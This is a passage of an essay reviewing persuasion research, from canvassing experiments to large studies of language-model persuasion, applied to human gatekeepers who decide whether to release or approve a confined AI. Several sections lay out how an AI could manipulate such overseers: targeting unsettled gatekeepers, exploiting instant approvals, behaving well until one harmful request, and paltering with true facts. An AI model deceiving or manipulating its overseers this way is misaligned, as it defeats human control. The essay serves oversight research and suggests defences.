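By the paper's calculation, the estimate of 0.13 points means a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and even the most optimistic reading of the evidence gives only one in 175. The figure for primaries is much less certain, since the seven estimates behind it range from 0.4 to 42.3 points.

Kalla and Broockman worked with a national canvassing organisation, which first enrolled voters in long surveys on many subjects so that they would be less likely to connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then visited the voters and gave either a persuasive talk or a placebo one, and the voters answered more surveys afterwards. The organisation could persuade voters in some campaigns. It raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia.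 In August 2016 it raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by roughly 6 points, but the effect among the same voters had gone by election day.

The paper attributes the difference to what voters already know. Near a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments from both sides, so a canvasser has little to add. In a primary, all the candidates come from the same party, and ballot measures carry no party label, so a new argument can still sway voters.

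Gatekeepers, like voters, differ in how settled their views are. Someone who has thought for years about whether to release a confined AI, has heard the usual arguments and has a firm rule against it resembles a loyal party voter just before an election. An approver facing an unfamiliar request about an obscure piece of software is more like a voter reading a ballot measure for the first time. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that firm prior views protect people better than general scepticism does, and that an AI would be most persuasive when its gatekeeper has no settled view.

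The fading of early effects matters much less for a gatekeeper than for a voter. A campaign that persuades someone in August needs the effect to last until November. An approval can take effect at once, so an AI needs the change of mind to last only long enough for the gatekeeper to click a button. An organisation that makes its gatekeepers wait before granting anything gives them time to return to their earlier view, which the rules of the AI-box game did not allow.

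The zero is also an average, and some voters were easier to persuade than others. Kalla and Broockman report that the organisation ran early experiments to find which groups responded, and could then concentrate on those voters. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polling, experience and intuition. A persuader who can test many approaches and learn which people respond can therefore get results where the average message fails. Kalla and Broockman also leave open the possibility that someone will find better messages. Canvassers have a few minutes and a script, so these results don't put a limit on what a more capable speaker could do in a long conversation.

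### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has argued that people can't understand a statement without at first believing it. The idea comes from the philosopher Spinoza and contradicts Descartes, who thought that we can understand a claim before deciding whether to accept it. On Spinoza's view, rejecting a claim we find false is an extra step after understanding it, and distraction can prevent that step.

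Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested whether distraction makes people more likely to believe false statements. In a typical experiment of this kind, participants read invented definitions from the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal telling them whether each one was true or false. Sometimes the researchers distracted them as the signal appeared. Later, participants were more likely to remember false statements as true if they had been distracted. In the three experiments of *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert and his colleagues gave people false information about a criminal defendant or a college student, in some cases while they were busy with something else or short of time. The busy or rushed people were more likely to believe the information, judging by how harshly they sentenced the defendant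 or how much they liked the student.

Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. If someone tells you it isn't, you can't conclude anything from that, so you don't bother to store the correction. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

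This is a good answer to the Hopi experiment. It works less well for the study about the defendant, because whether someone did what he is accused of is plainly relevant to his sentence. The evidence suggests that people can withhold belief from claims they care about, but do so less reliably when they are busy or rushed. This is a bigger problem for an approver with a long queue than for a gatekeeper who has a whole evening for one request. But even that gatekeeper may tire, and several people who played the AI-box game described it as exhausting.

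### Why assuming honesty usually works

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that people presume that those they communicate with are being honest. He thinks this habit is sensible because most communication is honest and checking everything would be slow, but it leaves people open to occasional deceit. They drop the presumption when something makes them suspicious.

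The habit of approving makes sense when bad requests are rare. Suppose the approver who receives 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, becomes suspicious of 20% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Bad requests are twice as likely to make her suspicious, but she will suspect only two of them along with 99 good ones, so about 98% of her suspicions will be wrong. If her colleagues complain each time she acts on one, she will probably learn to stop doubting. Her judgement of each request is not foolish, but eight of the ten bad ones would have got through even before she stopped.

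Sperber and colleagues object that a person has to notice when suspicion is appropriate, which already requires some vigilance. But they accept that people may lean towards believing what they hear, and that this could be rational when most speakers are honest. So the disagreement is largely about whether people are always checking at a low level or start only when something triggers them to. For many purposes this makes little difference. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street find that truth-default theory makes many of the same predictions about behaviour as a rival account, in which people judge honesty from whatever information is available. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, also allows for "remarkable gullibility" in people who can nevertheless reject information that is implausible or comes from a doubtful source.

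The difference matters more for someone who already expects manipulation. Unlike most approvers, a gatekeeper talking to a confined AI has been warned, so she stops presuming honesty before the conversation starts. Truth-default theory therefore gives no reason to expect her to believe whatever the AI tells her.

### What fraud does and doesn't show

The number of people who lose money to fraudsters seems to count against Mercier's view that people are careful. In its catalogue entry for Levine's book *Duped*, the Canadian distributor UBC Press cites the investors who trusted Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, as an example of the truth-default, and even calls humans "hardwired to be duped". Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. The man's business card was false, and Mercier never got the money back.

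Fraud shows that people can be talked into handing over valuable things. Madoff's investors had reason to be careful, since their own money was at stake.

The amount people lose to fraud doesn't show how gullible they are. Suppose that fraudsters take £2,000 each from 50 people, £100,000 in total. If they phoned 100,000 people to find those 50, then 99.95% of the people they called kept their money. If they phoned 100, half of them paid. Victims' reports don't include how many calls the fraudsters made. Fraudsters can also pick people who seem trusting and drop the rest, so the success rate among those who stay on the line is weak evidence about everyone else.

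Many frauds also work by impersonation rather than persuasion. Someone who gives money to a fake doctor pretending to be in trouble is right that a doctor in trouble deserves help, and wrong only about who he is dealing with. An AI that openly says what it is and argues for its release can't rely on that mistake.

Fraud is still profitable at a low success rate because calls cost little. An AI that could approach thousands of approvers would have the same advantage, but an AI that had to persuade a particular person who was expecting the attempt would not.

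### What changes when the speaker is an AI

Mercier's examples of failed persuasion mostly involve one message for a large audience. A conversational AI can find out what the listener already believes and build an argument from it, as Barbara does with Andy, and it can do this again each time the listener objects. According to the theory of epistemic vigilance, this is how a speaker should expect to convince a doubtful listener, so the theory doesn't imply that people will resist a capable AI the way they resist propaganda. Vigilant listeners accept good arguments, and they will also accept bad ones that they can't distinguish from good ones.

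A gatekeeper can also go wrong by treating an AI's arguments as she would treat a human's. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing the AI is a good idea. With human speakers, in this invented example, she would hear a convincing argument 50% of the time if release were a good idea and 5% of the time if it were not. Such an argument is ten times as likely in the first case, so on hearing one she should raise her estimate:

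(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

Now suppose the AI is so good at arguing that it would produce a convincing case 95% of the time if release were a good idea and 90% of the time if it were not. The calculation becomes:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

A convincing argument from a capable AI is almost no evidence that release is a good idea, because the gatekeeper would probably have heard one just as good if it weren't. If she keeps using the rule that works with humans, she will be about eight times too confident that release is a good idea. A gatekeeper who knows this can refuse without finding the flaw in the argument. But if she can check every step and premise herself, the AI's skill is irrelevant and the argument should count in full. A gatekeeper who discounted everything a capable AI told her would also lose much of the benefit of having one.

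The cues that people use to judge speakers may also work badly on a machine. An AI in a text conversation has no face, and it can sound equally fluent on subjects it knows well and subjects it doesn't. Its goodwill is even harder to judge. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people who deal with one another repeatedly have a reason to stay honest, since a lie that helps them now may damage their reputation later. A confined AI that expects to be free once the gatekeeper agrees has much less to lose by lying to her.

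There is a little evidence about how people judge a chatbot as a speaker. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted by treating it as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues warn that other people may defer to a chatbot without looking critically at its claims because they imagine it draws on all available knowledge. The quotations show only that some people dismiss a chatbot's arguments because of what they think it is, and they come from people who already held the beliefs it was attacking. Wardle and colleagues also argue that most experiments on AI persuasion don't measure what participants think the chatbot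 is, so an average effect could hide both reactions.

Dismissing the AI as naive is a poor reason to refuse, but it would do no harm to a gatekeeper who should always refuse. An approver who did the same would turn down good requests. Deference is riskier for both, and it may grow with experience. Sperber and colleagues observe that people trust Google's search rankings without knowing how Google produces them, because the rankings have usually worked. An approver may come to trust an AI for the same reason after granting several hundred of its requests without trouble. That record is evidence of competence but weaker evidence of goodwill, since an AI that wanted one harmful approval could behave well until it made that request.

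## How far do language models move people's opinions?

A language model can answer every objection at length for as long as the other person keeps typing, while a doorstep canvasser has only a few minutes. That ought to make the model more persuasive, and since 2024 researchers have run large experiments to test this. In the largest, a chat of about nine minutes moved people's ratings of political statements by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Earlier studies had mostly found AI no more persuasive than people.

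### Why the early comparisons ended in a tie

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) combined 121 randomised experiments with a total of 53,977 participants. Across roles such as virtual assistant, robot journalist and doctor, AI was as persuasive as humans overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only studies that compared language models directly with humans. In the seven it found, with 17,422 participants, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't mean that models and humans were about equally persuasive in every study.

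Many of the contests also gave the AI little chance to use its advantages. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early OpenAI models, to write a single message of under 200 words. A competent person can also write 200 good words, and a single message can't answer objections. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political opinion, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. In their 2026 contests with expert humans, the AI lost its lead when they limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

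The format can't be the whole explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people conversed with a version of Anthropic's Claude, which showed no significant advantage over campaign advertisements. Newer models did have a significant advantage. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model, format and subject statistically, and found that conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. But their analysis also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and they warn that 12 results are too few to support it.

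### The conversations about conspiracy theories

The best-known result to upset the early picture came in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot use evidence to argue with people about conspiracy theories those people had named themselves. Belief fell, and the researchers described the reduction as durable in their paper's title. Conspiracy believers had seemed unlikely to respond. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, facts are unlikely to do much to change beliefs tied to someone's identity, and appeals to group loyalties or moral values should work better.

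In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar reduction among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, whose average belief fell 12.1 points from 55.

The 2024 result is weaker evidence about the most committed people, who most resemble a determined gatekeeper. Wardle and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in their theory.

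### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science*, examined why some models persuade better than others. They involved 42,357 people, counted as 76,977 participants because some took part in more than one of the three experiments. Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven.

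The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training (further training after the main training run), its instructions, and the information it had about the person. Each change below is an addition to the average persuasive effect.

| What changed | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the main training run, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, commercial models only | 0.32 (no reliable link) |
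| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model picks each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| A second model picks each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Extra training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to argue from facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Differences in post-training sometimes outweighed differences in size. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, and the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same gain from size alone (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160). GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computation as GPT-4o, yet it was slightly less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o.

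Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies were more alike. If a small model can catch up through training aimed at persuasion alone, an organisation can't judge how persuasive a system is from its general ability.

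The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Models did worse than with the plain instruction when told to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Human campaigners favour both techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the weaker results may reflect how models carry out these techniques, since people may not credit an AI with empathy.

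Language models seem to persuade people partly by making many factual claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation was correlated with persuasiveness, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average. If each claim adds 0.30 points, the extra claims account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which these conversations exceeded the average.

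### How much it helps to know the listener

Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about AI that tailors its message to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. They also trained models on conversations that included this information. None of these methods added more than one point.

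Adapting to a listener may still make a model more persuasive. The models in the non-personalised conversations could respond to whatever the person typed, and conversation was much more persuasive than a fixed message. A profile supplied in advance added little, but a few facts about a stranger's politics are a poor substitute for what an AI could learn about an approver over months of working together, such as which objections she raises and which requests she doesn't read closely. The experiments didn't test that kind of knowledge.

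### More persuasive and less accurate

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points less often than the older one. When its instructions emphasised facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

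The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it became no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, raises the simpler possibility that a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of reliable ones and starts using worse ones.

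A gatekeeper who checked the AI's claims would therefore catch some falsehoods, and if she knew that three claims in ten were wrong, she would have good reason to distrust the rest. But she would have to check 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and removing the false ones might not remove the AI's effect on her opinion.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues compared newer models with campaign videos in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants in the United States. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 on average. The chatbots also argued against a $15 minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement.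 The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the video blank, and the researchers had to adjust a figure from their earlier study instead.

These percentages count people who end up on the persuader's side, so they can't be compared directly with the 9.4 points from the British experiments, which are an average movement along a scale. The comparison with advertisements also favours the chatbots, because the typical participant exchanged seven messages with a chatbot and received 614 words from it, which takes far more time and attention than a short video. A campaign deciding how to spend its money would want to know the effect per minute of a voter's attention, and how many voters would agree to chat.

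The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants, and the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Here the models differed noticeably.

| Model | Share of people moved to the chatbot's side (pp) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The margins of error around these averages are wide, partly because all four models were much better at moving people towards the more left-wing position than away from it. But the models ranked in the same order on both policies. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. That fits the change since their earlier study, but not the differences between the four models in this one. They cite Grok 4's score on a very hard general examination as about double that of an OpenAI model released three months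 earlier, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four.

Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that persuasion depends on facts. They used the same fact-heavy instructions as the British experiments and found no overall benefit. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with them and 20.4 without. Another model rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques, and the use of sources and numbers had no relation to how far people moved. The largest movements were in conversations where the chatbot urged the person to do something, such as sign a petition, while movements towards its position were smaller where it rebutted the person's arguments. They warn against treating these techniques as causes, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already coming round and to argue with someone who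 isn't. The number of claims therefore seems to matter for some models and instructions, but not in general.

### When the AI argues for something false

In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested whether AI is persuasive because it argues for what is true, as the 2024 conspiracy study might suggest. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

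In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safety training raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them, a difference that could easily be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with permission to lie, was about as willing to promote the theories and almost as good at it. Compared with the people it told the truth, those it misled rated its arguments as stronger and said they had learned more.

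In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points towards it, and 16% of those who heard the case against moved at least 40 points away. But these people started near the middle of the scale, where a 40-point move is enough to make someone nearly certain, whereas a determined gatekeeper would start near zero.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.55 points, and left its success at debunking them almost unchanged. In 15% of cases the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded some people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering. Checking claims one at a time may therefore fail to protect a gatekeeper, because every claim may be accurate.

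Among later models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points. Claude had the largest effect, and about 41% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% for the other two. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was instructed to raise it. Developers therefore have some control over what their models will argue for. This helps limit misuse by people who rely on a well-behaved model, but it doesn't protect a gatekeeper from an AI that is itself trying to get something from them.

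### Whose opinions moved, and what the ratings measure

Nearly all these numbers are paid volunteers' survey ratings of their own opinions. No participant had a duty to say no, or anything to lose by changing their mind. The researchers also had good reasons to choose opinions that could shift. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their first ten political positions partly because the public moderately supported them, and Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure. One person who rated a theory about aircraft trails at 49 went up to 99 after talking to the chatbot that promoted it, then down to 10 after a second conversation in the same sitting that corrected the first. That person probably didn't hold a firm view to begin with.

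Survey experiments can also overstate persuasion. The campaign video in Chen and colleagues' experiment moved 13.5% of viewers, while campaigns on ballot measures gained about 3 points in the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected. The comparison is loose because the issues and methods differ, but it suggests that an effect measured in a survey minutes after exposure may be several times larger than the effect of similar persuasion on voters in everyday life. There is no obvious reason why this would not apply to AI.

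One explanation for such a gap is that participants guess what the researchers want and oblige them. Costello and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this explains their own results. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory believed it more, but were hardly more willing to post in its favour on social media. Someone eager to please would probably have claimed to be willing to do that too. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI conversations got more people to sign real petitions. But in those experiments, how much people learned from a conversation predicted how far their opinions moved, not whether they signed. If granting a request is more like signing a petition than reporting an opinion, the facts that change opinions may not be what persuades a gatekeeper.

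AISI notes that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a survey. This doubt applies less to gatekeepers than to voters, because most voters can end the conversation, while a gatekeeper has to read what the AI has written about its request as part of the job.

People also differed in how easily the AI moved them. Across Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who heard the case for a theory believed it more than people who heard the case against it, by 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. It would be useful to know which effect is stronger for an engineer who approves an AI's work every day, since she may well both use it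 often and trust it.

### How much remains a month later

Wardle and colleagues object that this research mostly defines persuasion as a short-term change between two surveys, when what matters is whether the change lasts and affects people's behavior. Hölbling and colleagues make a similar complaint about the studies in their review. A rating given a few minutes after a conversation may have changed only because the AI's arguments are still fresh.

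The 2025 British experiments give the best evidence that these changes of opinion are more than politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. An effect of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4. Few people would still be answering politely because of a chat they had a month earlier. One or two short conversations had really changed opinions, though most of the effect had gone. The result covers only one model and the people who answered the follow-up.

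Correcting an AI's false claims can undo their effect faster than waiting for it to fade. After Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. An organisation could apply this by getting a second account of a request before anyone acts on it. But the study's correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false, and a gatekeeper's colleagues would seldom know that.

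None of these experiments followed people who talked to the same AI week after week. Hölbling and colleagues point out that persuasion outside the laboratory usually builds up over repeated contact, and that researchers don't yet know whether the effects of AI would accumulate or people would get used to it. An approver who deals with one system every working day would have this kind of repeated contact.

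## Do AI systems already out-persuade the best human persuaders?

In October 2023 Sam Altman wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023) reported the post for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, and the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces it. Altman gave no date and didn't say which sense of superhuman persuasion he meant. Researchers can test whether AI persuades better on average than the best humans by setting it against skilled people, but winning such a contest would not show that it could talk every person into anything.

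By October 2025 Altman was worrying about persuasion that nobody intends. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a live Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he imagined AI models that "accidentally take over the world". In his scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from those conversations and at some point "just subtly convinces you of something". Cowen replied that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

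An AI that talks with a great many people can persuade some of them by accident, even if it argues no better than the best humans. A gatekeeper who has used a model every day for two years may have picked up some of its outlook before it asks her for anything, and a resolution to refuse is little help against a view she doesn't know she has acquired. No contest between AI and human persuaders tests for this.

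### The prediction that AI would not pull ahead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made nearly the opposite prediction in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI far outperforms people only at tasks where some human limitation, usually speed, matters a great deal, as it does in chess, and they think few real-world tasks are like this. In others, including forecasting elections and persuading people, they think chance determines much of the outcome and trained humans already do about as well as possible. They therefore predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

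Narayanan and Kapoor included self-interest in the prediction because they think most persuasion tests require too little of participants. In one example they give, an earlier evaluation of dangerous capabilities in language models, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without being persuaded by an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such results show that an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. They also admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as a persuader's limited patience.

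Their prediction would reassure an organisation about only some of its gatekeepers. An engineer who approves a bad change to a program harms her employer and perhaps the public, but she may lose nothing herself, so the AI doesn't have to persuade her to act against her own interest. Releasing a dangerous AI would be against the gatekeeper's interest, but the AI would argue that it wasn't dangerous, and a gatekeeper who believed it would think that letting it out was in her own interest.

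### How OpenAI tested persuasion, and why it stopped tracking it

Two months after Altman's post, OpenAI, which he runs, published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for catastrophic risks from its models. Persuasion was one of the four risks it tracked, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated a model "medium" if it could persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. It reserved "critical" for a "superhuman persuasive threat", a model that could convince "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". That is close to the ability to persuade anyone of anything. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

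OpenAI's tests could not have detected a critical model. Its *o3-mini System Card* describes a test in which models replied to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators scored replies by models and by Reddit users from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. A randomly chosen AI reply beat a randomly chosen human one about 80–90% of the time. OpenAI said that clear superhuman performance would mean a figure far above 95%. But the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds. Even a model that beat 95% of Reddit replies might lose to the other 5%, which would include those by the best persuaders.

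In other tests, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from another AI, GPT-4o, which had an imaginary $100. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model tested, by asking for as little as $2 or $3. OpenAI's research tool, deep research, got paid less often but took more money overall. These results may reflect GPT-4o's weaknesses more than people's. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium risk for persuasion, but wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because persuasion in the real world also depends on personalisation, scale and repeated contact.

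In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criteria they fail. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with them through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

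Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even among the risks OpenAI set aside for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

OpenAI's reasoning makes some sense for political propaganda, which works slowly and would be hard to blame for thousands of deaths. It makes less sense for a gatekeeper, because a single approval could remove a safeguard against one of the harms OpenAI still tracks. The 2025 framework does include research on models that undermine their own safeguards, but OpenAI's examples are deception and sabotaged code, not persuading a human approver. The decision isn't evidence that the models were unpersuasive.

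### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best test of whether AI persuades better than skilled humans is a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, first published in June and later revised. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which. Three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policies, and the fourth measured donations to charity. A typical policy conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AI was one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

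The researchers tried hard to find good human opponents. They began with ordinary online workers, then ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 workers and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The last group came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each as canvassers.

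| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Human effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
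| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, up to £1,000, about £10 per conversation | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI beat every group. The debaters and tournament winners had a strong reason to try, since they were paid in proportion to their effect, with £15 per conversation for matching the AI. The average payment was about £8.50.

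A group average could hide one or two people who were better than the AI, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. Each estimate was pulled towards its group's average, a standard correction that keeps a few lucky conversations from inflating someone's result. Without that correction, three people were significantly ahead of the AI, but about 16 would have been by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to identify an exceptional persuader with any confidence. But the researchers found no sign that some debaters were better than others, so it is unlikely that one of them was exceptional.

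The AI also led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, perhaps because people already in favour had less room to move. Knowing more about the issue reduced the lead only slightly, from 7.0 points to 5.4. Humans said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

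### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters study the AI, because players of some board games have improved by studying the programs that beat them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The coached debaters still did better than any other human group, and the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each figure comparing people only with the AI from the same experiment.

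Limiting the AI worked much better. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues made some copies of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as the debaters did. The difference in persuasiveness between the coached debaters and the limited AI was then 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

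Narayanan and Kapoor named speed as the main human limitation but thought it was irrelevant to most real tasks. In typed conversation, however, speed seems to account for the AI's whole lead over the best debaters. This makes their caveat about humans working in teams with simple tools more important, because several people with a stock of prepared text could answer far faster than one person typing. The experiment couldn't test this because its software blocked copying and pasting and didn't let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed the humans down.

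An organisation could copy the speed limit by capping the length and frequency of an AI's messages to its gatekeepers. That might remove the AI's advantage over a champion debater, but the AI would still be as persuasive as one. A cap could also make it harder to explain a good request properly.

### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it can make more fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Coached debaters made between four and five, judging by the reported increase.

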